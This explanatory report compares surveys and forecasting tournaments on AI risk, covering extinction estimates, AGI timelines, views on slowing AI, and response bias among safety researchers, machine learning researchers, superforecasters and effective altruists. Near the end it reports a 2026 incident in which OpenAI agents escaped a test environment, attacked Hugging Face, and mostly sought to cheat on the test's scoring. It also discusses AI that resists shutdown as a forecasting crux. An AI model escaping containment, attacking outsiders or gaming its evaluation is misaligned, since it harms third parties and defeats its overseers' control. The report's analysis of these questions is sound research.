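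The smallest probabilities in the table need particular caution. In the same project's experiment with members of the public, asking for odds of "1 in X" lowered extinction estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect among experts, because most had settled views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that an effect a thousand times smaller could still matter a great deal. At the time, nobody had run the experiment on either group.

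### Why so few people changed their minds

The tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan for the two groups to converge on good predictions. FRI paid people for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how much long-term risk others saw in AI.

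Their explanation is plausible, but the pattern could also arise without any distortion, because someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates are better evidence of a distorted view, though they show that worried participants misjudged other people, not that they misjudged AI. The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey made a similar error about their own community.

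Some participants blamed the format. One said his team had about a dozen people, mostly anonymous usernames. Comments often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the details. One forecast about pandemics had taken him 90 minutes. Another participant had wanted to set up calls because he couldn't remember ever changing his mind in a written comment thread. A third thought being on a team had made people stubborn.

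Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of extinction risk. In the top fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among 5 AI experts. Hadshar says this would justify giving low estimates more weight if reciprocal scores track accuracy. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and many of them may know each other. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. Five experts are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

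### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four were about AI's performance on tests, including three standard benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

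| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by much more. How much this should raise trust in the experts depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and treated as a single result, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

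Experts predicted faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

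The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Taken individually, neither group's members beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

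FRI then found that the most accurate participants did not agree about long-term dangers. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the results give no reason to believe worried forecasters over unworried ones in general, or the reverse.

These results do weaken one argument for the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, which is that they deserve the benefit of the doubt because of their good record. They earned that record mainly on political and economic questions about the next year or two, and they did worse than the experts on AI. But the chance of extinction also depends on whether AI systems become hostile and whether people can stop them, so forecasters who underestimate a benchmark score haven't necessarily underestimated that chance.

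More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Eight weeks of debate between concerned and sceptical people

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many of the tournament's participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller project that focused only on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

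FRI recruited 22 people for two groups that already disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom FRI found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. The debate was therefore roughly between effective altruism's AI specialists and sceptical generalists. It can't show how common either view is, because FRI chose participants for their views.

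Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |

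The debate may not have caused even the small change in the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently takes control but people remain numerous and rich wouldn't count. If it had counted, the gap between the groups might have been larger or smaller, since they could also disagree about that outcome.

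Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the cause of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader objected that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the concerned group's opening claim, that many things must go right for humanity to survive and some of them are unlikely. The omission matters because this claim reverses the burden of proof. If survival needs five independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival is only 59%. A sceptic who thinks extinction needs five unlikely steps will instead multiply small probabilities and get a tiny risk.

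Failure to agree isn't unusual in *adversarial collaborations*, which are research projects that opponents in a dispute carry out together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such work whether it had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% said it had, 24% said it hadn't and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### What would change their minds by 2030?

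FRI asked both groups to look for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. It then calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap between the two groups.

In an invented example, a concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Both forecast whether testers will find, by 2030, an AI system that can copy itself and resist being shut down. The concerned person gives this an 80% chance, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 27% if it happened and lower it to 17% if it didn't. The sceptic gives it a 20% chance, and would move to 4.2% or 0.2%. To be consistent, each person's possible future estimates, weighted by the chance they give each outcome, must average to their present one. For the concerned person, 0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 17% = 25%.

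The gap would be 22.8 points if testers found such a system and 16.8 points if they didn't. If the real chance is 50%, halfway between the two people's guesses, the expected gap is 19.8 points, about 18% smaller than it is now. If they had agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap would not have shrunk, because each person's average would have stayed the same. For a crux to be good, people must therefore disagree about the next few years as well as the long run.

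The best crux FRI found was very similar to the one in the example but much weaker. It was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Most of the disagreement would remain in 2030 whatever happened. This fits the earlier tournament, in which experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments but not about extinction.

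The groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that demonstrably seek power. Economic effects and most measures of AI's abilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. They may have trusted their peers to notice important news, or been reluctant to disagree with them. Either explanation would support the idea that concern about AI spreads among colleagues.

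### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of several bad outcomes from AI within the next 1,000 years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being (below 4 out of 10). The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics thought it was spread more evenly across the millennium.

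Both groups also thought powerful AI was very likely to arrive this century. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. When FRI asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

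The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that physical abilities would matter as well as cognitive ones, and that some tasks would keep needing people for a long time, though they did not doubt that machines could match humans. The concerned participants argued that humans drove many large mammals to extinction after reaching new continents, and they expected an AI more intelligent than us to be similarly dangerous to us.

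Concerned participants also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader suggested that they had little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the historical record has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that an argument of this kind that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is not strong enough to overcome the usual unreliability of long arguments about the future. The reply is a fair point, but FRI picked the sceptical superforecasters because they were sceptical, so their resistance is weaker evidence than a random group's would be.

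The concerned and sceptical experts may disagree less about what to do than about probabilities. Many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ depending on whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. At launch, it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

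None of the four professions in LEAP's published comparisons corresponds to safety research. Some safety researchers are probably among the policy specialists, who include staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but also people from general think tanks. It is unclear how much safety researchers' forecasts would differ if they were counted separately. In the first three waves, FRI compared each profession with every other on each relevant question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individual experts disagreed widely, but their professions did little to predict their forecasts.

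The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the eighth wave of the LEAP survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median predicted year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

FRI's definition of AGI is demanding. It requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

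The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, experts put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives unconditional chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. Someone who held all these median views would therefore expect the chance of AGI to reach 50% between 2050 and 2065. ESPAI's combined forecast for HLMI, which also covers physical tasks, was 2042.

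LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show individuals changing their minds, which ESPAI can't. In both 2025 and 2026, FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 one of the century and 10 something comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. Four months of paid persuasion produced less convergence on extinction, although AI's importance is a much less contentious subject.

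An early result also suggests that LEAP's members still underestimate how fast AI will progress. METR estimates the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted that the best model would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

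LEAP is of little use for comparing views on extinction. FRI usually studies such risks in separate projects. It has said that some later waves of LEAP would include them, but the findings it highlighted from the eighth wave contain no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. In that wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

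### An error in reporting LEAP's scenarios

An early LEAP result shows how a complicated question can mislead readers. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would outdo any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer. FRI first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

But FRI had asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. Someone could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, just as a pollster can expect a candidate to get 45% of the vote and give them only a 10% chance of winning. An EA Forum reader spotted the problem, and FRI corrected its report. In fact, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid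 scenario and 28% the slow one.

LEAP's AGI question also depends on a panel vote, but in this case FRI asked for the probability that more than half of panellists will agree, so the 80% is a probability.

### MIT's assessment of 24 risks

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, including professors, government policymakers, risk managers from large companies and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. In a Delphi study, experts usually answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

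The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each, they divided 100% probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the period from 2025 to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as usual, and once assuming that they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger. In the first scenario, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. In the second, it was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

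These estimates are far higher than those from the tournament, where AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Most of the difference probably comes from how each defined catastrophe. In the tournament, it meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. MIT's examples included a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. A wave of AI fraud could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. MIT also reports means, while the tournament's figures are medians.

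The number of risks above 10% is also hard to interpret because the risks overlap heavily. One large cyberattack could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and security failures. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%, but with this overlap it could be much lower. MIT's figures show which dangers worry a broad group of experts, but they can't be compared with anyone's P(doom). Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers led the list, and false information was also in the top five.

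## The three groups side by side on risk, timelines, pace and research priorities

Safety researchers expect more danger from AI than machine learning researchers do, and differences in question wording can't explain the whole gap. They also seem to expect AGI sooner and to favor slowing AI down more strongly, but the size of both gaps depends heavily on the questions compared. Effective altruists are harder to compare with the other two groups because surveys have mostly measured how they rank AI risk against other causes. About 70% rate it highly, but only about a third call it a top priority.

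### The figures in one table

| | Safety researchers | Effective altruists | Machine learning researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | May 2021: median 30% that AI not doing what its deployers want makes the future "drastically less" valuable. February 2026: median 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | | December 2024: median 10% for AI causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with no deadline |
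| Timing of AGI or HLMI | Early 2024: most did not expect AGI within five years. February 2026: median 2033 for a 50% chance that AI can do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | | December 2024: 50% chance by 2042 that machines can do every task, and by 2098 that they can do every occupation |
| Pace of development | Early 2024: over 60% agreed that they supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development" | | December 2024: 34% would be most optimistic about the future if AI progressed more slowly than now |
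| Priority of safety research | February 2026: 15% put technical safety research among the three or fewer fields most in need of more resources | 2024: about 70% rated AI risk a top or near-top priority among causes | December 2024: 72% wanted more or much more safety research |

The figures for machine learning researchers come from ESPAI, as Portfolio reports them. The early 2024 figures come from AE Studio, and the February 2026 ones from attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. The safety column includes people who work on governance or strategy as well as technical safety researchers. Bensinger's form, which he reproduces in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, had a separate box for each group.

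Three cells are empty because the surveys of effective altruists covered priorities among causes, and the answers don't give a probability, a date or a preferred pace. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, which started with a median of 25%, doesn't belong in the first empty cell. Its members came partly from the effective altruism community, but the institute chose them because they were worried, so they don't represent effective altruists in general.

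### Risk

By the medians in the table, safety researchers consider a catastrophe two and a half to three times as likely as machine learning researchers do, but the ratio depends on which surveys are compared. The 2020 survey of safety researchers by Clarke and colleagues had a median of 10%, the same as ESPAI's in 2024. The estimates in Bensinger's survey were at the high end even for people worried about AI. One reader who had collected about 15 earlier estimates found that Bensinger's results were roughly the fourth highest, although most of those earlier estimates came from people at the organisations Bensinger had surveyed.

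The means differ more consistently. They were 23%, about 40% and 34% in the three surveys of safety researchers, compared with 16.2% in ESPAI 2023 and 18.3% in ESPAI 2024. The summit attendees' median was 25%, so at least half of them put the risk at 25% or more, while only 26% of ESPAI respondents did.

The attendees' question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, which raises their figure. One attendee said that most of their estimate came from indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Still, the median would fall to ESPAI's 10% only if causes unrelated to AI made up 15 of the 25 percentage points, which is hard to believe of people who mostly work on AI. The attendees also considered only the period before 2100, which should have lowered their figure relative to ESPAI's, since ESPAI's general question had no deadline.

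Recruitment is a bigger problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a self-selected audience and reports a median answer about ten times ESPAI's. The small differences in wording and date are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

When worried people choose careers in safety research, the groups really do differ in their views, though the difference isn't evidence of who is right. An organiser may also invite the most worried members of the field, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Both kinds of selection probably affected the summit survey, and nobody has measured either.

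The best evidence that question wording doesn't explain the gap between the groups comes from the small 2025 survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Safety researchers rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated much more firmly than the others did. Only about seven safety researchers answered, but the disagreement is in the same direction as in the larger, separate surveys.

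Some of the gap may reflect what people are willing to write down. One participant in the 2020 survey recalled feeling odd about answering 65% when they expected reputable colleagues to say 10%, even though they thought the form was anonymous. Academics may feel this discomfort more strongly, since some people Field and colleagues interviewed said that bringing up self-improving AI at a university invites ridicule.

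People can also disagree while giving similar numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). ESPAI's median of 10% covers disempowerment as well as extinction and has no deadline. Someone who gives 10% to all of that can't give more than 10% to extinction in the next ten years, and would presumably give much less.

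Other individual estimates are higher still. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a number he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented among them. The interviews therefore can't show how common such views are inside the companies.

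### Timelines

The summit attendees' median date of 2033 is nine years before ESPAI's date for HLMI and 65 years before its date for full automation of labour. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the questions differ. The attendees estimated when AI could do more than 90% of jobs. Full automation also concerns whole jobs, but it is harder because it includes the hardest tenth. HLMI concerns tasks rather than jobs, and requires AI to be able to do all of them.

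ESPAI's respondents predicted a 56-year gap between two milestones that should arrive at almost the same time. If a change of wording can produce a gap that large within one survey, different definitions could fully explain a gap of a decade or two between surveys. Even specialists confuse these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes ESPAI's HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is the much easier milestone from Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll.

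The survey dates also matter. ESPAI's 2023 wave took place in October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The next wave came 14 months later, and the HLMI forecast moved from 2047 to 2042 between the two. The summit survey followed after another 14 months. If machine learning researchers' forecast had moved by the same amount again, it would have been 2037, only four years after the attendees' median.

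The attendees agree with each other on timelines much more than machine learning researchers do. The middle half of the attendees' dates ran from 2031 to 2036, and nobody gave a date after 2045. One forum reader estimated from ESPAI's 2023 chart that the middle half of individual forecasts for full automation of tasks or occupations ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Differing definitions alone are unlikely to produce such a large difference, and part of it must come from asking 59 people who go to the same event.

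AE Studio's five-year question can't be converted to a median date. Suppose one researcher gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within six, while another gives it a 5% chance within five years and a 50% chance within sixty. Neither expects AGI within five years, so both would probably disagree with the statement, even though their median dates are 54 years apart.

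The same thing would happen with real forecasts. ESPAI's combined forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Only 22% of the summit attendees in 2026 gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030. Most people in both groups would presumably have said no to a question about the next five years or so. AE Studio's result is therefore consistent with alignment researchers having either much shorter timelines than machine learning researchers or the same ones.

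Differences in survey dates and definitions of AGI can reverse the order, making machine learning researchers appear to have shorter timelines than alignment researchers. About 66% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while most of AE Studio's alignment researchers did not expect it within five years. The Cybernews poll came two and a half years later and used an easier definition.

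Some evidence supports the common belief that safety researchers expect AGI sooner. In the 2025 survey with identical questions, they rejected the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, while academics were close to neutral. But the statement is partly about worry, so someone with long timelines could also reject it.

### Pace

More than 60% of alignment researchers supported "pausing or dramatically slowing" AI, and 34% of machine learning researchers preferred a slower pace. The two questions differ in several ways, so the gap of about 26 percentage points is only a rough comparison. Correcting for some of these differences would widen the gap, while correcting for others would narrow it.

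AE Studio asked about a pause or dramatic slowdown. ESPAI's 34% includes people who would be happier if AI progressed somewhat more slowly, and 9% chose "much slower". If "much slower" is the closest match to AE Studio's question, the gap between the two surveys is about 51 points.

The questions also measure different attitudes. ESPAI's 34% can include people who would feel more hopeful if AI progress were slower but oppose every practical way of slowing it, so it overstates support for a slowdown.

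On the other hand, ESPAI made respondents choose one pace from a list, whereas AE Studio let its respondents agree or disagree with a single statement. Some of the 29% who chose the current pace in ESPAI might have agreed, at least somewhat, with a statement in favour of slowing down, in which case 34% is too low.

The Cybernews poll's question, about what should happen to the development of the most advanced systems, is closer to AE Studio's wording. According to Playtech, 55% wanted a slowdown or a temporary halt, which would leave a gap of about five points. But the poll was small and took place after a summer of alarming incidents, so the result may reflect changes in opinion since 2024 as well as the wording.

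The gap is about 51, 26 or 5 points, depending on the comparison. The UCL question that Tech Brew reports, on whether to develop AI as quickly as possible, doesn't narrow this down, because a person can oppose maximum speed and still be satisfied with the current pace.

Press reports sometimes blur these distinctions further. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* describes the "Pacing the Frontier" letter as an appeal to the US government to slow AI down, although its signatories asked only for the means to do so if necessary.

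A direct comparison on pace again depends on the 2025 survey, which included few safety researchers. They were more inclined than other respondents to wait before building AGI. Safety researchers are probably more cautious about pace, but the surveys don't support a more precise statement.

### Priority of safety research

The last row of the table doesn't show that machine learning researchers value safety research more than safety researchers do, because the two groups answered different questions. ESPAI asked whether there should be more safety research than there is now, and the 72% who said yes didn't have to give anything up. The summit attendees could pick at most three fields from a list of 14, nearly all of them ways of making AI or the world safer. If everyone had picked three at random, about 21% would have chosen technical safety research. The 15% who did choose it therefore reflects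 how attendees would balance the effort to reduce existential risk, not whether they think technical safety research should grow.

The effective altruists' figure of about 70% is close to ESPAI's 72%, but it comes from yet another question, in which they compared AI risk with causes such as global health and animal welfare. A machine learning researcher who wants more safety research could still think malaria should be funded first, and an effective altruist who puts AI risk first could prefer to fund policy rather than research. The three groups therefore can't be ranked on this row.

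The groups agree more than one might expect about which dangers from AI deserve attention, and they are clearly not far apart in their concern about how people will use it. The summit attendees' top choice for more resources was preventing people from using AI to seize power, with 43 of 59 saying "more" or "much more". They leaned very slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, though they may simply think that misalignment already gets its share of the money. The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues also often raised the concentration of power, and in the Cybernews poll it was one example of the structural risks that came ahead of misalignment.

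### Illustration: what a 10% response rate allows

If AI Impacts invited 1,000 researchers and only 100 responded, 51 of those 100 might put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, as in the 2024 survey. The views of the other 900 would be unknown. The true share among all 1,000 could then be anywhere from about 5% (51 in 1,000), if none of the 900 would give such a high answer, to about 95% (951 in 1,000), if all of them would.

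Neither extreme is believable. AI Impacts found that 2023 respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which would be surprising if fear of AI largely decided who took part. But the calculation shows that confidence in ESPAI's results has to come from checks like this one rather than the number of respondents.

When comparing groups, the direction of the bias matters more than these limits. Critics usually suspect that worried researchers are more likely to answer ESPAI. If those who put the risk at 25% or more were twice as likely to respond as the rest, their true share would be about 15% instead of 26%, and machine learning researchers would differ even more from the summit attendees. The true share would be half only if the worried researchers were about a third as likely to respond as the rest. Non-response in ESPAI is thus more likely to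 shrink the measured gap on risk than to create it.

AE Studio's figures don't allow even this much, because its surveys have no response rate.

Even if everyone invited to a survey responded, the results would still depend on who was invited. The Decoder reports that 53% of participants in the AAAI survey were from North America. In the Cybernews poll, 21.4% were from North America, 43.7% from Europe and 26.2% from Asia. Geography could affect the answers, since in 2023 ESPAI respondents educated in Asia gave higher risk estimates than other respondents.

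### Illustration: what overlap does to a gap

Suppose alignment researchers give AI risk an average rating of 4 out of 5 as a cause, and effective altruists who do no alignment work give it an average of 3. The true gap is one point. If a fifth of respondents to a survey of effective altruists are alignment researchers, the survey average will be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2, and the gap will appear to be 0.8 points.

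When a comparison group includes safety researchers, the measured gap generally shrinks by the fraction of the group they make up. This overlap can make two groups look more alike, but it can't create or reverse a difference. It has little effect on the comparison with machine learning researchers, because safety researchers probably made up less than a tenth of ESPAI's 2023 sample. At that share, removing them would widen a 26-point gap in the survey to at most about 29 points.

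The problem is larger for effective altruists and varies by survey. The EA Survey is open to alignment researchers, so its results partly reflect their views. AE Studio tried to exclude them from its sample of effective altruists, which exaggerates how much their views differ from those of a movement many of them belong to.

### Answers from before the summer of 2026

Most of the figures in the table are from 2024 or earlier, and even the February 2026 answers predate the events that put AI risk in the headlines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it.

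Such an incident could change both the groups' average level of concern and the gap between them. A safety researcher who already expected AI agents to behave like this has less reason to raise their estimate of the risk than a colleague who considered it science fiction. If people update in this way, machine learning researchers will have moved towards safety researchers since 2024. But the incident may also have frightened safety researchers, who are especially aware of how little they can do to prevent another, in which case both groups could have moved by the same amount.

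In the Cybernews poll, taken afterwards, 30.4% of respondents said it was highly plausible that a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% said it was somewhat plausible, and 7.8% said it was not plausible at all. "Plausible" has no fixed probability, and no earlier poll used the same question, so the answers can't show whether opinion changed.

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) takes a survey with the same headline result, apparently this poll, as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. But a third of ESPAI's respondents already preferred a slower pace in December 2024, and the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance as early as 2016, so the unease is older than Sandle's account suggests.

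### Where safety researchers are in the minority

In the surveys, most machine learning researchers consider a catastrophe less likely than safety researchers do and favor a less drastic response. Attendees at the safety summit typically put the chance at 25% or more, but about three quarters of ESPAI's respondents put it lower, and only 9% supported a much slower pace. In UCL's survey, at most 12% named existential risk, loss of control or a related fear as their main worry about AI.

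Most machine learning researchers agree with safety researchers on more modest claims. A majority wants more safety research, and 51% give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, though a small response bias could account for that result. In the 2025 survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But most machine learning researchers probably wouldn't support an immediate pause, unless opinion has changed as much as the Cybernews poll suggests.

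A minority of effective altruists think AI should come before everything else. In the EA Survey, 35% called AI risk a top priority, and no other cause scored higher. In AE Studio's sample, only about 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus. AE Studio didn't ask alignment researchers to rank causes, so its survey doesn't show whether they would put AI first. Some may have chosen the field because it suits their skills.

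AI safety researchers are less isolated among highly engaged effective altruists and employees of the movement's organisations, who give AI risk a higher priority than other members do. A safety researcher who works at one of those organisations could easily believe that the whole movement puts AI first.
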